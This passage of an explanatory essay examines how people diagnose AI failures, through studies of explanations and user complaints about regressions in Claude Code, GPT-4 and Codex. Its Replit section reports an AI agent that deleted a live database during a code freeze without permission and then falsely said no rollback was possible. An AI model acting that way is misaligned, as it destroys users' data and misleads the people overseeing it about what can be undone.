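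Correcting one answer doesn't fix the fault for the next user unless the company changes the system. A company can do this by training on complaints, but the results so far are mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training models on feedback from conversations improved their scores on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a harder test.

Accurate corrections can improve a system's answers in new cases, at least in a narrow task. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turned corrections to 299 questions about clinical trials into reusable rules. On 1,201 questions not used for the corrections, the share of completely correct answer tables rose from 52.6% to 68.5%. The researchers simulated the corrections from reference answers, so the corrections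 were much more reliable than a typical user's would be. Lay people's corrections would probably help less, as participants' labels in the newsgroup experiment helped less than ideal ones.

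## Does it help when the system explains itself?

A person who wants to correct an AI system usually has to work out the cause of a failure from the output alone. Designers can provide more evidence by having the system explain itself. The explanation might be a message about what went wrong, a picture highlighting the parts of a photograph that most affected the result, or a statement of what would have changed the result. Chatbot users can also ask why the last answer was wrong. In some experiments, explanations clearly improved lay people's diagnoses. In others, they made people more confident but no more accurate, or left them with a new false belief.

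### A robot that reports what stopped it

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) had people recruited online diagnose a simulated robot's failures. The robot was supposed to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter, but each time it failed for one of six reasons. For example, the carton might be hidden or out of reach, or the robot's controller might be faulty.

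Participants first watched the robot succeed three times, then diagnosed six failures without an explanation. They then diagnosed twelve more and learned after each one whether they were right. One group still received no explanation, while the other four each received a different type of message.

| Content of the message | Message when something is hiding the object |
|---|---|
| Failed action | It could not find the object |
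| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because something is hiding it |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning its surroundings but could not find the object |
| Failed action, history and context | It finished scanning its surroundings but could not find the object because something is hiding it |

The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score rose between the first six failures and the next twelve, for naming the cause and for choosing a remedy. People whose messages included the context improved significantly more at naming the cause than people with no message or with a message that lacked context. They also improved more at choosing a remedy than people with no message. Including the history seemed to help too, though the evidence was weaker for remedies.

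The fullest message was the most useful, especially for faults that people couldn't see in the scene, such as a broken controller. Compared with no message, it significantly improved both diagnoses and remedies for these faults, but only diagnoses for visible problems.

Each group was small, with 13 to 15 people. The researchers had also excluded 10 of the original 80 participants because they got everything right before seeing any explanation, so the researchers assumed they weren't novices. This makes sense in a study of novices, but those ten had no room to improve, so the average gain is larger than it would have been among all 80.

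A message with context also states the cause, so people can name it just by reading the message. Choosing a remedy is a better test. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, compared two types of simpler message in a study of 45 participants. Both types helped people identify the action that had failed, but people chose significantly better remedies when the message also gave the context. If a person knows only that the robot couldn't move its arm to the carton, they can't tell whether to bring the carton closer or clear away the objects around it, because the arm fails in the same way whether the carton is too far away or blocked.

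This kind of explanation helps by doing the diagnosis for the person, so it has to be correct. Das and colleagues trained a program to write the messages from data about kitchen failures, then tested it in a simulated office. On average, it produced exactly the right message 82% of the time, and it tended to confuse objects that were too far away with objects too close to others. In a follow-up with 41 people, messages from the best version of the program helped about as much as messages the researchers had written, though the groups were again too small to rule out a difference. The robot could fail in only six ways, all of which the researchers expected ordinary people to understand, while a chatbot can fail in many more.

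### Seeing the snow

Another type of explanation highlights what influenced a prediction and leaves people to decide whether it should have. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method of this type. LIME removes parts of an input, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to estimate how much each part mattered to the original prediction.

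To test whether such explanations reveal a fault, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, the classifier labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

Participants saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. It had misclassified a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Participants said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

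| Out of 27 participants | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 | 25 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |

All 27 participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the researchers thought the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. The result therefore doesn't show what a lay person would have noticed. The study also had no comparison group that thought about the same photographs a second time without explanations, though the increase from 12 to 25 participants who suspected the snow is probably too large for second thoughts alone. Nearly half the participants had already suspected the snow, along with other features, and the explanations made them much surer of it.

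A less famous experiment in the same paper did involve lay people. It used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. The classifier correctly sorted 94.0% of messages from the same collection but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on details such as message headers and senders' names. People recruited online, who knew a little about religion but nothing about machine learning, saw ten messages at a time with the ten words that had most influenced each prediction. They marked the words they thought the classifier should ignore, and the software retrained it. Other people then repeated the process twice.

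Each round took a person less than four minutes on average, and the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages, which none of these people had seen. But in the experiment on film reviews, removing words did not improve the classifier. The newsgroup classifier's known fault was largely its reliance on irrelevant words, and the explanations showed people those words. People also made better corrections when the software selected messages that covered many of the influential words than when it selected messages at random.

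### When nobody knows what to look for

In the wolf experiment, the snow was easy to see, and both mistakes were clues that the classifier relied on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied faults that people had less reason to suspect. They added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images, then trained classifiers on them. One classifier estimated age from hand X-rays, and every X-ray of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag.

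To confirm that a classifier relied on the tag, they calculated a score:

spurious score = P(prediction becomes "before puberty" when the tag is added | prediction was something else without it)

This applies the causal test to one feature of the image. A classifier with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the tag, and one with a score below 0.1 for every feature tested counted as sound.

About half of the 200 people in the user study had trained a machine learning model, so the sample fell between lay people and practitioners. They judged whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use. Some saw only its predictions, and others also saw one of three types of explanation: highlighted parts of the image, the importance of named concepts such as stripes, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The researchers warned half the groups about possible spurious correlations.

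None of the explanations helped people detect the fault unless they had been warned. Even then, only the explanation based on named concepts helped, and only when the feature was visible. Someone has to choose those concepts in advance, so this method can only confirm a fault that someone already suspects.

Part of the reason is that an explanation can only highlight what is in the image. If an engineer examines X-rays without a tag, the method has nothing to mark. When Adebayo and colleagues compared faulty and sound classifiers on images like these, the explanations did not reliably reveal which was faulty. A classifier's reliance on a blurred background is hard to detect even when the blur is present, because the highlighting doesn't show whether the classifier is responding to the blur or to something else in that area. Some methods also raised false alarms by highlighting a tag that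 the classifier was ignoring.

The main question in the user study was whether to recommend the classifier, so it tested whether people noticed a fault more directly than whether they could diagnose it. But people who don't notice a fault won't look for its cause. Explanations seem more useful to people who already suspect a problem, such as the users of Clarify, who described the errors themselves and got a score for their description.

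### Reading more into an explanation than it supports

People can understand an explanation correctly and still draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. In September 2026, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, reported interviews with nine people who had no training in machine learning. The participants studied an AI system's decision about a credit card applicant called Alex, with three explanations of Alex's score:

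- A chart of how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered the score.
- The smallest set of changes that would have given Alex a particular higher score.
- Curves showing how the score would change if one fact changed and the others stayed the same.

The participants generally read the information in the explanations correctly. But when they wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they rarely noticed it was missing and instead relied on assumptions about how the explanation worked. For example, four of them thought that if something had lowered Alex's score, the chart also showed which way to change it. Suppose Alex's number of past loans took 5 points off the score. Alex might have had too many loans or too few, and there is no way to tell which from the −5. Someone who acts on the wrong assumption could lower the score further.

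Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably solve the problem, even though together they could answer every question. Participants tended to pick a favourite and interpret the others to fit it. A chatbot that answered questions with another explanation didn't solve the problem either, because it never told people why their original inference was wrong.

The researchers then built a chatbot that did this and tested it online with 316 people. Each person studied either the chart of contributions or the curves, with or without help from the chatbot. They then answered ten questions without the chatbot. For six of these, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

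| Help received earlier | Chart: correct when the answer was available | Chart: correct when it was not | Curves: correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that stated the explanation's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also supplied a suitable second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The people who used a chatbot also spent longer on the study and had more practice, which may account for some of the gain. With the chart, their scores rose on the questions they could answer. Those scores would have fallen if they had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often.

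This happens to trained people too, since the data scientists who misread charts from InterpretML and SHAP were also confident that they understood them. It is unclear how much such misreadings make it harder to diagnose failures, because Xuan and colleagues asked about a score that nobody had said was wrong.

People can also mistake a fact about the model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ran two experiments with 364 people. Participants had to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some learned that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. Some of that group also read explanations of the prediction, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. The nine explanations covered factors such as advanced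 degrees, expensive haircuts and penthouse apartments.

In both experiments, people who read the explanations were more willing to recommend these steps to Tom than people who saw only the prediction. But they did not think the plant or the penthouse was a better sign of high pay. The explanations had made them more inclined to treat things that go with a high salary as causes of it. In the first experiment, the effect was fairly small, and it was weakest for advanced degrees and public versus private employment, which people already thought could affect pay. In the second, a note warning that AI systems learn correlations reduced the recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

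If an explanation shows that a model predicts higher pay for anyone with an office plant, the model may well have learned a spurious correlation. A reader who takes the explanation as career advice will miss this evidence of a fault. Tešić and Hahn didn't ask participants whether the model seemed faulty, so we don't know how many made this mistake.

### First impressions

People's early experience with a system also affects how they judge it, and explanations may not undo this effect. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (2022), Nourani, Roy and colleagues had 110 university students use an AI search tool to check whether kitchen staff in 30 cooking videos had followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples. Half the students started with rules that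 relied on its strengths, and half with rules that exposed its weaknesses. Some students in each half also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer and the tool's confidence in each item it detected.

Students who saw the tool's strengths first made more mistakes in checking the rules, apparently because they trusted it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. This is called anchoring, when an early impression keeps influencing a person's judgements even after they have seen evidence against it. The order accounted for only about 6% of the variation in each result, but the tool's explanations made no detectable difference to either.

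The students also predicted whether the tool would match particular images to a search. Those who had seen explanations were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 60.1% for those who hadn't and 50% for guessing. But the students who had seen explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. Users who think they already understand the system may stop looking for the cause of a failure too early.

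Practice at finding faults doesn't necessarily help either. In *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), 234 people used an AI system to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Some first practised on eight reviews, correcting the words the system had highlighted and deciding whether its verdict was right. The practice didn't improve their estimates of the system's accuracy, and they relied on the system less afterwards. The researchers suggest that seeing its weaknesses early may have discouraged people from using it. However, the practice reviews were unrepresentative, because the system got only half of them right, compared with 80% in the main task. People could reasonably have expected the worse performance to continue.

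### Asking a chatbot why it failed

The explanations so far came from separate software or from researchers. Chatbot users often ask the model itself to explain a failure. This is easy, and the reply usually sounds sensible, but it may not describe what happened.

A model answers "Why did you say that?" as it answers any other question, by reading the text it has received and generating a likely continuation. That text includes its earlier answer, but usually no record of the calculations that produced it. The model can therefore give a reason that fits the conversation but is false. For example, the shop's chatbot gave the refund period as 60 days because the outdated page did. If a customer asks why it gave that figure, it might apologise for misreading the policy. This sounds plausible because people often misread things, but the model had read the page correctly. A customer who accepts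 the apology will probably think the mistake was a one-off and won't tell the shop about the page.

A model's account of its own failure can also be right. If the outdated page is still in the text the model receives, the model may be able to quote the relevant passage and give the page's title. The customer can check these against the shop's website without having to trust the model's account of its own reasoning. But if the software has already removed the page from that text, the model may make up a passage.

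In July 2025 an AI agent gave a false account that could have been costly. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit, the service students used in the vibe coding experiment. Its agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Tom's Hardware, when Lemkin pressed it to explain, the agent replied that it had "panicked", made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and run commands without permission.

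The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin later wrote, in a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, that the rollback had worked. The Stack noted that Lemkin had seemed to believe the agent, although a rollback also reverses database changes, according to Replit's quick-start guide.

Lemkin could check the agent's claims about the deletion and the recovery. The data was missing, as the agent had said, but trying the rollback proved it wrong about recovery. He had no way to test whether anything like panic had led to the deletion, and "panicked" is what a person might say after a similar mistake. A user who believed the agent had panicked might try giving it calmer or firmer instructions. Replit instead began changing its platform. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that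 the company was automatically separating development databases from those used by live applications, improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan (Fortune, 2025). Keeping the agent away from live data prevents this failure whatever led it to run the commands.

This incident shows why a user should try a harmless remedy even when an agent says it won't work. It is a single case, known mostly through Lemkin's posts and Masad's replies, so we can't infer from it how often agents are wrong about what they can undo.

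### Fluent explanations from inaccurate models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) is a more systematic study. Lee gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which writer was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The youngest writer's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to an adult. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

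DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. Of its 114 explanations, 68 contained a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping", often about the model's own reasoning. But in the basic version of the task, it was the least accurate model and the most confident.

| Model | Accuracy in the basic task | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
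| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (from 2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Error rates can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o was wrong about as often as DeepSeek V4 but almost never mentioned stereotypes. How readily a model criticises itself therefore seems to depend on its writing style as well as its errors. Lee concludes that such explanations are better treated as plausible text than as reports of how the model reached its answer.

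DeepSeek V4's explanation may have been correct, since treating formal writing as a sign of age would produce many of the errors it made. But nobody applied the causal test, for example by making the 17-year-old's answer less formal and asking again. The study also can't show whether explaining a mistake helps a model avoid the next one, because the model had no access to its explanations from earlier sessions. It used only three pieces of writing, so the accuracy figures apply only to this task. The comparison does show that a detailed, apologetic explanation is a poor reason to trust a model's next answer.

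### Which failures an explanation can reveal

The robot's messages worked because they gave a cause that people could do something about. Software can provide such messages only for causes it records. A shop's software could, for example, display the title and date of every page its chatbot retrieved. Tom, who suspected an old page, would then have direct evidence for his diagnosis, and Priya, who blamed her own wording, might change her mind. Neither would have to rely on the model's output for an account of what it had done.

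| Source of the failure | Explanation most likely to help | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated document or failed tool | The document's title and date, or the tool's error message | The user has to recognise that the document is outdated |
| Ambiguous request | A list of the assumptions the system made | The system may not list the assumption that matters |
| Fault in the serving software | A status message based on the company's records | The software may not have detected the fault |
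| Spurious correlation that someone suspects | Highlighting, or a test of the suspected feature | Some methods raise false alarms |
| Spurious correlation that nobody suspects | None of the methods tested worked reliably | People don't know what to look for |

The first three rows are predictions based on the robot experiments, because none of these studies planted such faults in a chatbot and compared users' diagnoses with and without the messages. Even an accurate message could mislead people. A customer who sees that the chatbot retrieved a current page might conclude that the answer is correct, although the model may not have used the page. Telling users that the list shows what the model received, but not what it used, might prevent this mistake.

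## When users say a model has got worse

When an AI product gets worse, users who compare their experiences may notice a decline that each of them alone would have blamed on bad luck. But people also complain about products that haven't changed, and outsiders usually can't tell which complaints reflect a real decline. Occasionally a company investigates a wave of complaints and publishes what its engineers found, which lets us check the users' diagnoses.

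### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is a programming tool that uses Anthropic's Claude models to read and edit a project's files and run tests. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become careless and forgetful. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. On April 23, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic reported no such problems in its API, which lets other programs use the same models directly.

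The users who published detailed diagnoses were mostly programmers. They knew how to isolate a fault, and Claude Code had saved logs of their sessions on their computers, so they had much more evidence than a typical chatbot user. But they couldn't inspect Anthropic's servers or the model.

| Change | Dates | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Less intelligent work |
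| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Faster return to idle sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits running out early |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer words from a wordy new model | Worse code |

Claude models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the effort setting controls how much they write. At medium effort, the model did slightly worse in Anthropic's own tests but answered much faster. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent.

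Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it made an edit. The change on March 26 was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the cache, a stored copy of earlier text that makes repeated requests cheaper. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits early.

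The April 16 instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Several weeks of testing had revealed no problem. Anthropic then removed lines from the hidden instructions one at a time, a form of the causal test, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and the newer Opus 4.7. The company had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness helped it with hard problems, which may be why the word limits did harm.

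### Why the pattern was hard to see

The three changes affected different people at different times. The lower default affected only users who hadn't chosen an effort level, and the deletion bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Read together, the complaints made it look as if the product had got worse in a vague and inconsistent way.

The overlap could also make a correct diagnosis look wrong. Suppose a programmer suspected the effort setting and raised it to high on March 28. This would have corrected the lower default, but the deletion bug had started two days earlier. If she left her sessions open overnight, Claude Code would still have seemed forgetful the next day, and she might have concluded that the setting didn't matter.

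The writing instruction's effect was probably too small for any one user to detect. If someone's tasks normally succeed 70% of the time and the rate falls to 67%, they need about 3,800 tasks under each version to have an 80% chance of noticing, and the instruction lasted four days. It also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who did notice a change would naturally have suspected the new model, possibly wrongly.

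Anthropic's engineers also had trouble diagnosing the problems. They began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments hid the deletion bug, and the engineers needed more than a week to confirm its cause.

### The most detailed diagnosis

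In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, filed a report about Claude Code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), covered 6,852 sessions. The programmer Ben Vanik had Claude analyse the logs and write the text. One of the analysis's main measures was how many files the model read per edit.

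| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Vanik's report said that the model had got worse because it was reasoning less, and that Anthropic had then hidden this by removing the reasoning from users' logs. It also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to how busy its computers were.

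The symptom was real, and Vanik was right to suspect the amount of reasoning. But most of the drop in reading happened before March 4, the date of the earliest change in Anthropic's postmortem. In the week of February 16, the model was already reading only 2.8 files per edit. Vanik also wrote that the decline occurred with effort set to the maximum. If that's right, the lower default can't have caused it.

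Vanik had also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he went up to five to ten or more, across ten projects. The report's percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the good period and about 15,000 in the worst one. A different mix of tasks could therefore explain part of the decline. The report also says that a script for catching the model trying to stop work early triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before. This is weak evidence, because Vanik wrote the script in response to the new behaviour and took the phrases it matched from those incidents.

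The evidence for rationing is weaker still. The report estimated how much the model reasoned at each hour of the day and found the highest hourly figure was 8.8 times the lowest, up from 2.6 times before the logs stopped showing reasoning. But the highest figure, for one in the morning, came from only 13 samples. Without that hour and another with 50 samples, the ratio falls back to 2.6.

### Anthropic's first answers

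Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied on the discussion site Hacker News (as bcherny) that removing reasoning from the display did not reduce the reasoning itself. He named two other changes: the lower default effort, and "adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason at each turn. Only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain a decline in February.

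Later, Cherny read five transcripts from a user whose requests had all used high effort. The model had produced no reasoning in the turns where it made things up, such as a software version number, while turns with plenty of reasoning were correct. Cherny now suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts tried it and soon got similar failures.

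Anthropic's postmortem two weeks later didn't list adaptive thinking as a cause. The engineers may have ruled it out, or the deletion bug may have contributed to the failures Cherny saw. An expert with access to internal records had offered two diagnoses within a day, and the postmortem confirmed only one of them, the effort setting.

*Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's blog post that followed the dispute as it developed, describes another reversal. In mid-April, Cherny said the team had ruled out faults in the Claude Code software as the reason usage limits were running out. The postmortem later attributed such reports to the deletion bug. Anthropic had fixed that bug on April 10, so the two statements may concern different complaints.

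### Scoring the users

Other users offered simpler explanations in the discussion under bcherny's comment. One had not known about the lower default effort until the quality of the work "nosedived", and reported no terrible sessions after setting effort to maximum. Another said Claude had become unusable through a different programming tool that had hardly changed since December, and concluded that the tool was not to blame. This reasoning resembles a causal test, but the reported decline conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which only its own products had deteriorated. Either this user was mistaken about the decline, or there was a further fault that Anthropic didn't report.

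Users also investigated why their limits ran out so quickly. According to *Thinking Depth Regression*, Sean Swanson analysed 119,866 requests and found that from March 6, Claude Code began storing most cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. recca0120, another programmer, found the same change in 95 days of logs. *Thinking Depth Regression* later rejected this explanation because the postmortem attributed the problem to the deletion bug. But the bug began 20 days after the caching change, which Anthropic's staff had confirmed was intentional. The caching change and the bug could both have used up people's limits.

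The table scores the main diagnoses against Anthropic's account, separately for symptom, source and mechanism.

| Diagnosis | Symptom | Source | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default effort is too low | Right | Right | Right |
| Anthropic cut reasoning, hid this and rationed it by load | Right | Partly right | Partly right about less reasoning, unsupported about the rest |
| The cache expires too soon | Right | Close | A real change, but its effect is uncertain |
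| Anthropic is short of computers | Right | None named | Denied by Anthropic |
| The model itself has got worse | Right | Wrong | None offered |
| Users need to write better prompts | Missed | Wrong | Wrong |
| Users have raised their expectations | Missed | Wrong | Wrong |

Users identified symptoms well, sources less well and mechanisms poorly. The theory about a shortage of computers is hard to score because it includes a claim about motive. A lower default saves computation whatever Anthropic's reason for it, so a user could be wrong about the motive and still find the right setting. The table includes only diagnoses that attracted attention or appeared in one long discussion, so it can't show what share of all users were right.

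Blaming users' prompts was probably the most harmful diagnosis. Muratcan Koylan, an engineer quoted by Nolan, complained that people had made users question the quality of their own work. Users who accepted that diagnosis would have kept rewording their prompts while the fault remained in the software.

### How complaints about speed lowered quality

Anthropic had lowered the effort setting in response to complaints. After it released Opus 4.6 in February, users said that the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, and that it used up their allowance. They were right about the symptom, and reducing the reasoning shortened the waits. It also made the model's work worse, which is a regression in the sense used earlier, and led to many new complaints about the model's intelligence.

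Part of the problem was that a long wait is easy to notice and report, while slightly worse reasoning is spread across many tasks. The very long waits were also occasional, but the new default applied to everyone who hadn't changed the setting. Anthropic announced the change in the program and later added reminders that users could choose a higher level. Doing so took one command, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, after more customers said they would rather have better work and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

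Complaints also helped with the repair. Anthropic credited the users who had sent feedback from inside the program or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. Such an example is useful even when the user is wrong about the cause, because engineers can change one thing and run it again.

### The faults of 2025

Claude users had been through something similar in August and September 2025, with the three serving-software bugs mentioned earlier. Anthropic's public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by September 12. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains that one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and about 16% at its peak. About 30% of Claude Code users encountered it.

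The routing was "sticky", meaning a user's later requests tended to go to the same kind of server as the earlier ones. One programmer could therefore get a series of bad answers while a colleague got none. Comparing results would have misled them both, since the colleague's good answers would suggest the first programmer's requests were at fault.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by giving them a weaker model. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as denying that it ever reduced quality because of demand, the time of day or the load on its servers. The effort change six months later doesn't contradict this denial, since its stated purpose was to shorten waits. But it shows that a company can lower quality for reasons its denial didn't cover.

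### Had GPT-4 declined?

By mid-2023, many enthusiasts believed that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which OpenAI denied. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found large differences. The June version seemed much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that every number in the original test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller numbers. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", whatever the number. The model's usual guess had changed, which looked like a loss of ability because the original test contained only primes.

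Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. However, about 95% of the composites in the new test's range have a factor below 30, which makes them easy to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such numbers for that reason. The March version may have caught the easy composites and answered "prime" for the rest, so the new result doesn't show that it could reliably test for primes.

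The model's behaviour had changed. The June version mostly ignored a request to think step by step, and its average reply to these questions shrank from 638 characters to 4. When writing code, it had begun adding formatting marks that stopped the code from running if someone copied the whole reply. The share of programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10%. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% passed, a higher share than in March.

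A user would therefore have been right to say that the model's code no longer ran when pasted in, but wrong to say that the model had forgotten how to program. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence of lost ability, but concluded that people needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. Rewording prompts was sensible in 2023, but it couldn't have stopped Claude Code from deleting the model's reasoning in 2026.

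The programmer Simon Willison reached opposite conclusions in the two disputes. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, thought people were probably noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. Willison (2026), in a post about Anthropic's postmortem, accepted that the complaints about Claude Code were "grounded in real problems". Both judgements fitted the evidence then available, which suggests that it isn't safe to trust or doubt such complaints by default.

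More recent work confirms that models can still change without a change of name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Users rarely know how much a model's answers vary when the model has not changed, which they need for such comparisons. Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured this by giving each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. The March version answered 2.8% of questions differently the second time and the June version 7.0%, compared with 27% between the two versions.

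### Relying on the company's account

Anthropic is the only source for the causes of the 2025 and 2026 failures. It had good reasons to find them, but also reasons to prefer explaining the failures by specific faults it had repaired rather than by a shortage of computing capacity. Nobody outside the company can repeat its tests on the old software and servers. Its postmortem also leaves some complaints unexplained, including the February decline in Vanik's logs and a claim, reported by InfoQ (2026), that Claude Code was handing more tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

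Outside measurements are inconclusive. Nolan reports that the security company TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives few details of the method. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security weakness in 52% of tasks. Two older Claude models did so in 51% and 50%, so these figures are poor evidence of a recent decline.

Users could have run a better test themselves. One participant in the discussion with bcherny asked whether anyone had given the same prompts to Claude Code under a subscription and through the API. If the subscription version had done worse with the same model and settings, the fault would probably have been in the subscription service. If Claude Code had done worse than a different tool using the same API, the likely cause would have been Claude Code's own software. Nobody in the discussion reported doing this.

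Published postmortems also make users look right more often than they are, because groundless complaints seldom lead to one. Famous audits have the same bias.

OpenAI is a partial exception. In October 2025, it investigated complaints that Codex, its programming tool, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025), by Tibo and the Codex team, reported changes in behaviour and some smaller problems, but no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes reporting, in January 2026, a fault that the investigation had missed, along with its cause and a way to reproduce it. The fault came from a security measure that had been in Codex since October 1, a month before OpenAI published its findings. johnzfitch could trace it because the relevant code was public. It remains unclear how many of the original complaints the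 fault explains.
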